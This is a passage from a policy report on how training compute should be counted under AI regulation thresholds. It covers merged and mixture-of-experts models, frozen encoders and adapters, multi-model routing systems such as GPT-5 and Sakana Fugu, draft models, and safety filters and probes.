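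In both studies, the joined network did better than an ensemble of specialists, which weakens the analogy between the two. Branch-Train-MiX scored 47.9 against the ensemble's 43.4, and FlexOlmo scored 52.4 against 47.6. FlexOlmo also beat all its components on eight of eleven groups of tests, although it did worse than the best specialist in mathematics, poetry and code. Most of these gains were modest. They don't show that joining models creates entirely new abilities, but the joined network was clearly better than its largest component.

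There is also some evidence that training experts separately uses compute efficiently. Branch-Train-MiX scored 47.9, against 47.3 for a mixture-of-experts that its researchers trained as a single network from the same starting model, and it used 8% less chip time. In a similar comparison by Shi and colleagues, with four experts and equal compute, the network built from separately trained experts scored 47.8 against 46.3. Developers must report all the compute used to train an ordinary mixture-of-experts. If separate training produces at least as much capability per operation, there is little reason to leave out most of its compute.

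### Are the study's rules consistent?

Erben and colleagues use different rules for products that have a lot in common:

| How the developer combines trained models | What counts |
|---|---|
| Merging their weights | Shared base once, plus each model's own training |
| Fusing separate text, image or audio models | Training of every part |
| Building a mixture-of-experts from them, or using their weights as a starting point | Largest constituent only |
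| Keeping them separate in an ensemble | No combined figure |

Branch-Train-MiX fits two rows of this table. Its developers averaged the shared layers, about 2.3 billion parameters from each model, which is merging, and kept the feed-forward blocks separate as experts. The merging rule counts the full 1.04e23 FLOP. The maximum rule counts the starting model, the code specialist's training and presumably the joint stage, for a total of 9.4e22 FLOP. These totals fall on opposite sides of the 1e23 FLOP threshold that indicates a general-purpose model in the EU. The gap between them is well within the 30% margin of error, but the choice between the rules would still be arbitrary.

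An image encoder inside a larger network also fits two rows, since it is both a fused part and a set of existing weights. It would be a weak defence to say that an encoder adds something language models lack, while ten language models mostly duplicate one another. FlexOlmo's experts specialise in different subjects, and the study adds up the separate training of merged specialists even when their abilities overlap. The study's annex, which offers model guidance for developers, repeats the rules for merging and fused models but omits the maximum rule.

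Counting every stage once would remove the inconsistency. It would also make the original question less alarming, because the total would depend on how much training the ten models share. If a developer trained all ten from scratch, the total is 1e26 FLOP. If the models share a base that took 9e24 FLOP and each specialist added 1e24, the total is 9e24 + 10 × 1e24 = 1.9e25 FLOP. The networks described above all started from a shared model, so a tenfold increase is unlikely unless developers change that practice.

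The European Commission's (2025) guidelines already lead to this result, because their rule on reused weights has no exception for smaller parts. A provider that relied on the study's maximum rule could report too little compute, even though the Commission's research centre published the study.

### What frozen weights cost

An assistant that processes images usually needs a language model, an image encoder and an adapter. The adapter is a small network that converts the encoder's output for each small piece of an image into a form the language model can process alongside text. A developer can freeze both large networks and train only the adapter, which preserves what the large networks have already learned and saves some compute.

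How much compute freezing weights saves depends on where they are in the network. A trained weight normally takes 6 operations per token, 2 each for the forward pass, the gradient for the layer's input and the weight's own gradient. A frozen weight doesn't need its own gradient, so it takes at most 4 operations. It still needs the input gradient if there are trained weights earlier in the network, because the error has to pass through the frozen layer to reach them. If all the trained weights come later, each frozen weight takes only the 2 operations for the forward pass.

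In the two-weight example from the start of this report, the output is y = b × a × x and the error gradient at the output is −4. If a developer trains only a, the gradient for a is −4 × b × x, so the computer has to carry the error back through the frozen weight b. If the developer trains only b, the gradient for b is −4 × (A's output), so the computer needs A's output from the forward pass but doesn't have to send any error back through A.

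Suppose a developer has a language model with 100 billion parameters and an image encoder with 6 billion, and connects them with an adapter that has 100 million. The developer trains only the adapter, on 50 billion image pieces and 50 billion text tokens. Each image piece becomes one token for the language model.

| Part | Tokens or pieces processed | Operations per parameter | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
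| Image encoder, frozen | 50 billion | 2 | 6e20 |
| Adapter, trained | 50 billion | 6 | 3e19 |
| Language model, frozen | 100 billion | 4 | 4e22 |
| Total | | | 4.1e22 |

The language model accounts for almost all the compute, although none of its weights change. If the developer applied 6ND to the adapter alone, it would report 3e19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the real amount. Applying 6ND to every part would give about 6.2e22 FLOP, roughly 50% too high.

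Erben and colleagues count 4 operations for frozen weights and don't discuss the case where it is 2. Their formula would therefore double the encoder's share, from 6e20 to 1.2e21 FLOP, which hardly matters here. It would matter more if a large frozen network came before a small trained one. In their formula, "active parameters" also means the trained ones, but the same annex uses the phrase for the parameters that a mixture-of-experts uses on each token. A developer with both frozen weights and experts needs to distinguish the two meanings.

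The same operation counts explain the figure for FlexOlmo's experts. While an owner trains an expert, the public model's 7 billion frozen parameters take 4 operations each per token, and the expert's 4.3 billion trained parameters take 6, for a total of about 5.4e10 operations per token, assuming both experts process every token. Training one expert on 50 billion tokens therefore takes 2.7e21 FLOP, and training all seven takes 1.9e22 FLOP.

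### Whether a frozen encoder's earlier training counts

Training the adapter usually takes much less compute than training the two large networks. Suppose the language model in the example took 9.3e24 FLOP, the image encoder 9e23, and the adapter stage 4e22. The language model and the adapter stage together come to 9.34e24 FLOP, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 1e25. Including the encoder's original training raises the total to 1.02e25, just above the threshold.

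The joint-training rule works badly when an adapter connects a frozen encoder to a frozen language model. Training updates only the adapter, so a literal reading of the rule counts three separate models, including an adapter that does nothing useful alone. If the developer unfroze the encoder and language model for a few training steps, the rule would count all three as one model. The Branch-Train-MiX experiment with frozen experts is a good reason to give freezing less weight, because freezing the experts made almost no difference to what the finished network could do.

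Erben and colleagues would include the encoder's earlier training, because they add up the training compute of a fused model's parts. The European Commission's rule on reused weights also supports including it. The rule covers existing weights that a provider has integrated into its model, and an encoder inside the network is a clear case of this, though the rule doesn't mention encoders or frozen weights.

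Epoch AI follows a similar convention in its database of AI models. According to its documentation page *Estimation*, a model's training compute includes that of "pretrained base models used as components". Epoch AI generally treats later training of a pretrained model in a distinct phase as fine-tuning, which it records in a separate column. For the assistant, the earlier training of both large networks would count toward the main figure, while the 4.1e22 FLOP adapter stage would probably go in the fine-tuning column. A developer that copied only the main figure into a legal report could therefore leave out training that the law counts.

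The convention is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on whether the developer froze a component. But the reader must already know what the model is, and the convention doesn't cover how to count components that share a base. Epoch AI can also tolerate more uncertainty than a company near a threshold. Even its "confident" estimates have a 90% range from a third of the recorded value to three times that value, so including the encoder in this example would make little difference to the database.

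It is reasonable to object to including the encoder, because its 9e23 FLOP taught it to recognise patterns in pictures and probably did little for the assistant's ability to reason or write code. But if the compute total were adjusted for this, developers would have to decide how much each part contributed to general capability. It is better to count the encoder in full. A provider whose model passes the threshold only because of its encoder could then use benchmark results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced.

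The encoder's training should count because the adapter learned to use the encoder's internal outputs, and the assistant couldn't process pictures without them. The developer could instead use a separate image-captioning model to write a description of each picture for the language model to read. The two models would then have separate compute figures if neither had trained on the other's internal outputs and either could be replaced with another that reads or writes ordinary text. The assistant might still answer many of the same questions, but it would lose any visual detail that the caption left out.

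## Systems that use several separate models

The captioning model and the language model in the last example form a composite system, a product that uses several models trained separately and never together. Companies build such systems because models have different strengths and a small model can answer easy questions much more cheaply than a large one.

### What happens to one request

Suppose a developer pre-trains three language models from scratch, each with 100 billion parameters and on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, each takes 9e24 FLOP. The developer can combine them in several ways:

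- **Sampling and selecting.** All three models answer the request independently, and the system returns one of the answers. It can choose by majority vote, by having another model score the answers, or by running a check, such as a set of tests for computer code.
- **Routing.** A router reads the request and sends it to one model, while the others do nothing. Unlike the gate in a mixture-of-experts, it chooses between complete models that could each answer alone.
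- **Cascading.** A cheap model answers first. The system estimates how reliable the answer is, for example by checking whether several attempts agree, and calls a more expensive model only if the estimate is low.
- **Exchanging answers.** The models read one another's work. In a simple version, all three write drafts, and then one of them reads the drafts and writes the final answer.

The designs differ in inference compute, the computation used to answer requests after training. A model with N parameters needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. The table gives rough figures for an answer of 1,000 tokens, ignoring the compute for reading the request and the small amount used for routing or voting.

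| Design | FLOP per answer |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 2e14 |
| Sampling all three models | 6e14 |
| Routing to one of the three | 2e14 |
| Cascade: a model with 10 billion parameters settles 70% of requests, and one of the three handles the rest | 8e13 on average |
| Three drafts, which one model then combines | 1.4e15 |

### Counting three models of 9e24 FLOP

None of these designs changes any model's weights. Under the Frontier Model Forum's joint-training rule, the developer therefore has three models with 9e24 FLOP each. Together they took 2.7e25 FLOP to train, but none crosses the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' parameter-update test gives the same result, because combining finished models updates no parameters. If the developer built the same three models into one mixture-of-experts, that model's training compute would be 2.7e25 FLOP under the European Commission's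 rule on reused weights.

The result is less certain if the models share a base. Suppose the developer pre-trained one base with 8e24 FLOP and used another 1e24 to train each of three specialists. Each specialist has a total of 9e24 FLOP, but the developer has used 1.1e25 altogether. The Commission's guidelines treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Read literally, they make the three specialists one model above the threshold, even if only a router connects them. The Commission may have had successive versions in mind, not versions that run side by side, but a provider should settle this point before relying on three separate figures.

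### The GPT-5 router and its successors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a large commercial system made up of several models. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT used a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Users who reached their usage limits got a smaller version of each model.

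The GPT-5 system card names five models: gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking, a "mini" version of each, and a "nano" version of the thinking model for software developers. A sixth name, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to the thinking model with a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer, so it has no training compute of its own. OpenAI reported test results for the models separately. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, gpt-5-main 46% and the nano version 11%. OpenAI also separately decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and therefore applied extra safeguards.

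OpenAI therefore treated the parts as separate models in its testing, as the joint-training rule would. But the card's description of their training doesn't include compute figures or specify whether they share a base. The card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, but this describes their place in the product line, not the origin of their weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the shared-base problem applies to GPT-5.

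OpenAI planned to combine the models' abilities in a single model, and has since partly done so. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users on the free and Go plans to the reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By March 2026 it had moved the automatic option into a settings menu, the news site The Decoder reported. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would give Plus and Pro subscribers both instant replies and deeper reasoning, with a slider to set the amount of thinking.

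As of December 2026, this is still the main design. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers every level from Instant to Extra High for people who select GPT-6, while a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, powers the Pro level. ChatGPT may still switch to another model when a user reaches a limit, and in October OpenAI told Plus and Pro users that it could still switch automatically for safety. OpenAI also gives companies with Enterprise workspaces controls for automatic routing.

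The newer documents are no more informative about compute. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which introduced a family of three models, nor its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure in its section on training. But the change of design affects the count. In 2025, quick answers and reasoned ones could come from two models with separate totals. Now one model can produce both, so all the training for both abilities belongs in one total, even though the product looks much the same to its users.

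### Can a system do more than its best member?

Erben and colleagues again argue that an ensemble mostly uses abilities its members already have, and they give this as a further reason not to add up the members' compute. They accept that an ensemble can perform better than any one member. But if no member has the high-impact capabilities that the AI Act covers, they don't expect the ensemble to have them either.

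Counting the models separately is easiest to defend when the system answers single questions. Suppose three models each solve 60% of a set of problems, and their failures are independent. For 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the problems, at least one model finds the correct answer, so the system can reach that score if it can reliably recognise a correct answer. If it needs at least two models to agree on the correct answer, it reaches only 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. In both cases, the system solves only problems that at least one member could already solve. Real models also tend to fail on the same problems, so the gains are smaller.

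The argument is weaker for tasks with several steps. Suppose one model writes a correct plan 90% of the time but turns a plan into working code only 30% of the time, and a second model has these rates reversed. Either model alone completes 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the tasks. A system that plans with the first and codes with the second completes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Experiments with combining models have produced mixed results. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested a design in which several models propose answers and another model combines them. This worked better than having a model pick one of the proposals, and a larger and more varied group of models improved the results. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the varied group with repeated answers from the best model. Their version did 6.6% better than the mixed group on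 AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers, and 3.8% better on average across several other tests. Adding different models often meant adding worse ones, which lowered the average quality of the proposals, though mixing helped in some situations. Some of the apparent benefit of combining models may therefore come from making several attempts.

In more recent systems, a trained coordinator decides which model does what. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with 7 billion parameters as the coordinator. For each question, the coordinator writes a plan of up to five steps, assigns each step to one of seven models, and specifies which earlier answers that model can read. Its plans had about three steps on average.

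The Japanese company Sakana AI, where most of that team worked, turned the idea into a product. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. Fugu chooses one model for each input, while Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps. Both draw on a pool that includes Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

The next table shows averages of the published scores. The middle column shows the average score someone could get by looking up the best single model for each test and using only that model.

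| System | Best single model overall | Best single model for each test | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor, 7 tests | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| Fugu, 11 tests | 70.5 | 72.8 | 71.9 |
| Fugu-Ultra, 11 tests | 70.5 | 72.8 | 74.4 |

Two-fifths of the Conductor's advantage over GPT-5, its strongest member, could come simply from using the best model for each test. The remaining 1.5 points must come from choosing models well for individual questions or from having the models work on one another's answers. Fugu-Ultra also gained about 1.5 points over the middle column. It beat the best of the three named models on seven of the eleven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Its clearest gains were in programming, including 73.7 on SWE Bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

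A router can also lower performance. The simpler Fugu scored 59.0 on SWE Bench Pro, ten points below Opus alone. However, most of the single-model scores came from the companies that make the models, and differences in test set-up could explain part of any gap, in either direction.

To address the objection about repeated attempts, Nielsen and colleagues let each single model revise its answer up to five times. The Conductor still did better with about three calls. On three tests under restricted conditions, it averaged 61.9 against 52.3 for the best single model. But when every model had its maximum reasoning budget, the gap on the same tests fell from 9.6 points to 4.3. Part of a coordinator's advantage therefore seems to come from computation that a single model could have used itself.

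Fugu's results on Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, are closest to the example of planning and coding. Fugu switched between GPT-5.5 and Opus during a task, using Opus at critical points in debugging, and scored 80.2, compared with 78.2 for GPT-5.5. In a longer experiment, Sakana AI had each system improve the training program for a small language model over 123 successive trials. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

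There is little evidence about how much time, money and token use these systems require. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected early users' impressions and noted that Sakana AI did not state in its announcement how much the coordination adds to token use. The researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra extremely slow, taking 30 minutes on his usual coding tests. Another user built a small game with it in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. He preferred the game that Opus made.

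Erben and colleagues' argument holds up fairly well. None of these systems went far beyond what its members could do, and a gain of one or two points over a well-chosen single model is a poor reason to triple the reported compute. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so small gains could matter for a system whose members are just behind those models. Nielsen and colleagues compare the Conductor's gains of about three points on two difficult tests to the improvement between model generations.

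### Splitting a model to stay under a threshold

A developer with enough chips for a training run of 2.7e25 FLOP could train one large model and notify the Commission, or train three models of 9e24 FLOP and put a router in front of them. The second option avoids the presumption of systemic risk, but the resulting system performs somewhat worse.

Scaling laws give a rough idea of how much weaker each model would be if three models shared the compute used to train one. In the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so tripling the compute lowers the loss by about 5%. Each of the three models would therefore be noticeably weaker than the single large one, and the experiments above suggest that combining them would recover only part of the difference. Those experiments all combined existing models, so they don't measure this directly.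 A direct test would compare one large model with a combination of three smaller ones trained with the same total compute.

Specialisation could help, but every specialist needs general language ability before it can learn a subject well. Suppose a developer trains three specialists separately, using 9e24 FLOP for each, of which 6e24 is general training. The developer does the same general training three times, and without the two repeats the total would be 1.5e25 FLOP instead of 2.7e25. Training one base model and making the three specialists from it would avoid the repetition, but the Commission's broad definition of a model might then treat the base and specialists as one model with 1.5e25 FLOP.

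Splitting makes the least sense for a developer that is only slightly above the threshold. If it planned to use 1.2e25 FLOP, it could stop at 9.9e24 instead. By the same scaling law, the model's loss would be about 1% higher, and the developer would still have a single model that is simple to run.

Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to use several models, such as using less compute per answer. If the developer scaled parameters and data equally, the single large model would have about 173 billion parameters and use 3.5e14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. The same answer from one of the three smaller models would use 2e14 FLOP. A regulator therefore can't infer from the design alone that a developer split its model to avoid a threshold.

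The worry still has some basis. After brief extra training, the Conductor could work with a pool of only open models, and it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under restricted conditions. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", at a time when such controls had limited access to Anthropic's strongest models. That claim is about access, not training compute, and some early users found that Fugu-Ultra fell short of Anthropic's Fable in practice. But it shows that a company can market a combination of available models as a substitute for a restricted one.

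Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, partly because the Commission can designate models below 1e25 FLOP. This power works less well for products split into several models, because it applies to models rather than systems. The Commission would have to show that at least one of the three models meets the criteria, or that the three are really one model, and a high score for the whole product wouldn't be enough to show either.

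Very narrow specialist models could be even harder to bring under the rules, because they might not count as general-purpose. The speech-transcription model in the European Commission's guidelines is an example. A product could therefore be general-purpose even if none of its models is. But a specialist built on a capable language model would probably keep enough general ability to qualify.

Regulators have other ways to notice a split. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing benchmark results with declared compute and investigating models that do unusually well. Applied to whole products, this comparison would flag a system that performed like a 2.7e25 FLOP model but whose three models were each declared at 9e24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, whose total use doesn't depend on how a developer divides it among models.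 Employees would be especially useful because they may know why the company chose to train three models.

### When "trained together" and "one network" come apart

In the simplest cases, a developer trains two parts with one objective, and the parts pass internal numbers to each other. Both features suggest that the parts count as one model. Other systems have only one of these features, or include a trained part with neither.

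| Arrangement | One objective updates both parts | Parts exchange internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder and language model trained together | yes | yes |
| Frozen encoder and frozen language model joined by an adapter | no | yes |
| Trained coordinator that calls frozen models | no | no |
| Separate agents updated from a shared reward | yes | no |
| Draft model that reads a finished large model's internal values | no | yes |

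**Trained coordinators.** Fugu's coordinator is a language model with a small added layer that scores each available model. Sakana AI first ran the available models several times on a large set of questions and trained the coordinator to predict which would do best. It then tried many small random variations of the coordinator's weights on complete tasks and moved the weights towards the most successful variations. Training did not change the models the coordinator calls. They exchange text with the coordinator, and customers can exclude some of them without retraining.

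The coordinator is therefore a separate model, even though Sakana AI sells the whole system through one interface as if it were a single model. Adding the training compute of the models it calls would also count GPT-5.5's training again for every company that builds a router around GPT-5.5.

Deciding what belongs in the coordinator's own total is harder. Nielsen and colleagues trained their coordinator on 51,200 plans (200 rounds of 256). At three steps per plan, this meant about 150,000 calls to other models. If each call used 5,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion parameters, the calls took 1.5e20 FLOP. Updating the 7-billion-parameter coordinator on plans of 1,000 tokens would take about 2e18 FLOP.

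The calls count under Erben and colleagues' second question, because the answers depended on plans that the coordinator wrote at that stage of its training. Fugu's first set of scores is more like an ordinary dataset, because it didn't depend on the coordinator and Sakana AI could reuse it to train another one. Both amounts of compute are tiny compared with pre-training, which would take 4.2e22 FLOP for a model of this size even with only a trillion tokens.

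**Jointly trained agents.** Suppose a developer has a planning model (6e24 FLOP) and a coding model (5e24 FLOP). The planner writes instructions, the coder follows them, and both receive the same reward R if the program works. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the updates follow:

- gradient for the planner = R × ∇ log p(the planner's text)
- gradient for the coder = R × ∇ log p(the coder's text)

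Here p is the probability that a model gave to the text it wrote, and ∇ log p is the direction to change its weights to make that text more likely. In the two-weight example at the start of this report, the gradient for weight a contained the value of b. With the planner and coder, neither model's gradient contains the other's weights, and no error signal passes from one network into the other. But the planner still learns to write instructions that this particular coder can use, because only those earn a reward.

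If the shared stage takes 2e23 FLOP, the two models together total 1.12e25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. If they are counted separately and the shared stage is split evenly, their totals are 6.1e24 and 5.1e24, both below it. The Forum's brief doesn't define "end-to-end", and training two models on their joint success could fit the term.

The closest case that Erben and colleagues discuss is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations, another learns to detect them, and each improves the other. Erben and colleagues count the computation of both networks. This supports counting the two agents' whole shared training stage, but it doesn't settle whether the coder's earlier 5e24 FLOP belongs in the planner's total, because adversarial networks usually don't train separately for long beforehand.

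A practical test would be to replace the coder with a similar model that never trained with the planner. If the pair works about as well as before, the planner and coder are separate models, even though they trained together. If performance falls sharply, they have adapted to each other enough to justify reporting one compute figure for both. An auditor could run this test without retraining, since the models communicate in text. A single set of weights counts as one model however many roles it plays, so no test is needed for the version of the Conductor that can call itself.

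**Draft models.** A large language model normally needs one forward pass for every token it generates. To save time, a developer can train a small draft model to predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks together in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model underestimated, in proportion to the size of the underestimate. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone. If each predicted token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the draft model predicts four tokens at a time, one pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average instead of one.

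Some draft models take the large model's internal outputs as input, as well as its text. These draft models would pass the previous section's suggested test for networks with pretrained parts, because the developer trained them to work with another part's internal outputs. But they add nothing to the large model's capabilities, so the Commission's general rule gives no reason to include them.

A developer can also build the draft model as extra layers and train them with the large model from the start. The joint-training rule would then include those layers, although they play the same role in answering requests as a separate draft model. The draft model adds little compute in any case. Training one with 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6e21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the training compute of a 9e24 FLOP model.

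## Safety filters

A safety filter checks a user's request, the main model's reply, or both, and estimates whether the text breaks a safety policy. Like a draft model, it runs alongside the main model and adds nothing to what that model can do. The Frontier Model Forum uses this arrangement as its example of a composite system, in which each model has its own compute figure.

The rule is easy to apply when the filter shares nothing with the main model, but some developers build filters from the main model's weights, and others attach them to its internal layers.

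### How a filter works

An input filter checks a request before the main model answers it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. A developer can use both. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for a filter released in 2025, describes a drawback of each. Input filtering catches unsafe content early but also blocks requests that the main model might have handled safely. Output filtering blocks only replies that the filter judges unsafe, but the main model has already used compute to write them. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations than output filtering but caused more refusals.

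To train a traditional filter, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training adjusts the filter's weights until its predictions match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the policy itself is never part of the filter's input, so the developer has to retrain the filter whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the policy and the text as input and reason about how the policy applies, which takes more time and compute. OpenAI has a similar internal tool and often uses small, fast classifiers to select which content gets this slower check.

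Most filters start from a general language model, and turning it into a filter takes little compute. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes how developers made several of them. WildGuard started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and was trained on 86,759 samples. The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and used 2.8 million samples. If each sample had 1,000 tokens, that training took about 1.3e20 FLOP. Pre-training a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2e23 FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much. A filter's compute figure therefore depends almost entirely on whether it includes the base model's training.

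### Four ways to build the same safeguard

Suppose a developer has a main model with 400 billion parameters, which it pre-trained on 21 trillion tokens using 5.04e25 FLOP. It wants its chatbot to turn down requests for help with crimes, and has 100,000 labelled examples of 1,000 tokens each. It could do this in four ways:

- fine-tune an unrelated model with 8 billion parameters as a classifier
- fine-tune a copy of the main model as a classifier
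- freeze the main model and train a small probe that reads its internal activations
- train the main model itself to refuse

| Design | New compute | Main model's total | Filter's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent classifier | 5e18 | 5e25 | 7.2e23 |
| Classifier made from the main model | 2.4e20 | 5e25 | 5e25 |
| Probe | up to 8e19 | 5e25 | not meaningful alone |
| Refusal training | 2.4e20 | 5e25 | no separate filter |

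The new compute is at most 0.0005% of the main model's total. The designs differ mainly in how much earlier training the filter inherits.

The Forum's example is an independent classifier. Its training compute of 7.2e23 FLOP, about 1.4% of the main model's, is reported separately. The parameter-update test gives the same result because training the classifier does not change the main model's weights.

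Whether a published filter is independent depends on which model it screens. Llama Guard 4 is independent of a Mistral model but not of Llama 4 Scout, which Meta made it from. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model in which each expert layer has one shared expert and sixteen others that a gate selects from. Meta removed the gate and the sixteen experts from each of these layers, leaving only the shared expert, so the result was a dense network with 12 billion parameters. Meta then trained this network on labelled text and images, without further pre-training. A developer could apply the 6ND formula to the 12 billion parameters that Meta kept, but those were trained together with the ones it removed. Counting Scout's whole pre-training run would be the cautious choice, as it is for an encoder taken from a larger network.

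In the invented example, the main model and the classifier copied from it are two branches of one base. They count as two models under the joint-training rule, each with about 5e25 FLOP, although the Forum would have the developer report only the best variant of a foundation model in each period. They are part of the same model under the European Commission's broad definition, so the base counts once. Adding their full totals would give 1.01e26 FLOP, just above California's threshold, even though the developer has done only 2.4e20 FLOP of extra work.

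### Probes and refusal training

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe turns these into a safety score. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a trained weight, adds the results and averages the sums over all the tokens in the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate probes that read a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of them did about as well as a prompted Gemini model used as the filter, and took less than one ten-thousandth of the compute to run because the main model had already computed the activations. Google used the findings when it put probes into its public Gemini products.

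Training a probe takes little compute for the same reason. All the trained weights come after the frozen ones, so each frozen weight takes at most 2 operations per token. For the invented model, running the 100 million tokens through the network takes up to 8e19 FLOP. Training a probe of 16,384 weights for 1,000 passes over the stored activations adds only about 1e16 FLOP. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests worked poorly on long ones, and that training on long requests would have taken more than ten times as much compute. Even ten times 8e19 FLOP is less than 0.002% of the main model's compute.

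Read literally, the joint-training rule makes the probe a separate model, because training updates only the probe's weights. But the probe can't process text without the main model. If its reported training compute had to include the main model's, a filter with 16,384 weights would be listed at 5e25 FLOP. The test suggested earlier for networks with pretrained parts works better here. By that test, the probe is part of the main model because it was trained on that model's internal outputs, and its training adds very little to the total.

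A developer can also combine these designs. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors overall than either filter alone, though the margins of error were wide. Gemini was instructed to act as a filter, so it needed no further training.

The compute totals are a poor guide to how well these filters work. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, which would be 8 billion parameters for a 400-billion-parameter model. If the result applies to the invented example, the probe and the independent classifier would be about equally good, although the probe adds at most 8e19 FLOP and the classifier accounts for 7.2e23. A detector they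 made by fine-tuning only the main model's final layer did better than separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size.

Refusal training is the only one of the four designs that changes the main model's weights, so it counts under both the joint-training rule and the parameter-update test. The European Commission counts all compute that directly updates the weights, although Recital 111 of the EU AI Act might suggest leaving refusal training out because it isn't meant to enhance capabilities. SB 53 covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without an exception for safety.

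### Filters above the EU's 1e23 indicator

The independent classifier's 7.2e23 FLOP is well above the 1e23 that indicates a general-purpose model in the EU. Even very small filters can exceed that threshold. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters, the same size as the smaller YuFeng-XGuard. Training it took 1.3e23 FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. A filter also has to generate language to meet the indicator. Llama Guard 4 does, because it writes out whether a text is safe and which categories of harm it falls under, but a probe that produces only a score doesn't.

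Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model above the indicator is still not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. This exception probably covers a filter that can do little except label text. Some filters keep the abilities of the model they came from, so the exception may not cover them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in 2025, are fine-tuned versions of its open gpt-oss models. OpenAI's model page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, describes them as intended for safety work only, but the larger filter is hard to describe as narrow. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 80.9 on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, compared with 81.3 for the original model, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025).

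The filters also inherit a lot of compute from their base models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million chip-hours for training the larger base model on Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, as in the Commission's worked examples, that is about 3.7e24 FLOP. This is probably too high, because the model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. By the 6ND formula, it would have needed about 120 trillion training tokens, more than three times the largest dataset in the Commission's examples. At an eighth of peak speed, the total would be about 9e23 FLOP, still far above the indicator. The smaller base model needed just over a tenth of the chip-hours, which puts its total at roughly 1e23 to 4e23 FLOP.

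Whether a filter counts as a general-purpose model may not matter much in practice. Under the Commission's broad definition, OpenAI's filter would count as part of gpt-oss rather than as a new model. Another company that fine-tunes an open model into a filter would fall far short of the one-third criterion for becoming a provider, because such fine-tuning takes so little compute. Paragraph 20 is therefore most useful to a company that pre-trains a model from scratch and uses it only as a filter.

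The filter in the chatbot example at the start of this report took 2e24 FLOP to train. That is large for a filter but possible, since gpt-oss-safeguard-120b may have that much training compute. With a more typical filter of 7.2e23 FLOP, adding the filter's compute to the main model's would change the result only if the main model had between about 9.3e24 and 1e25 FLOP.

### Whether to exempt safety work

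Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, including tests for national security risks. Erben and colleagues warn that safety training can also improve capabilities and that exemptions would make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent.

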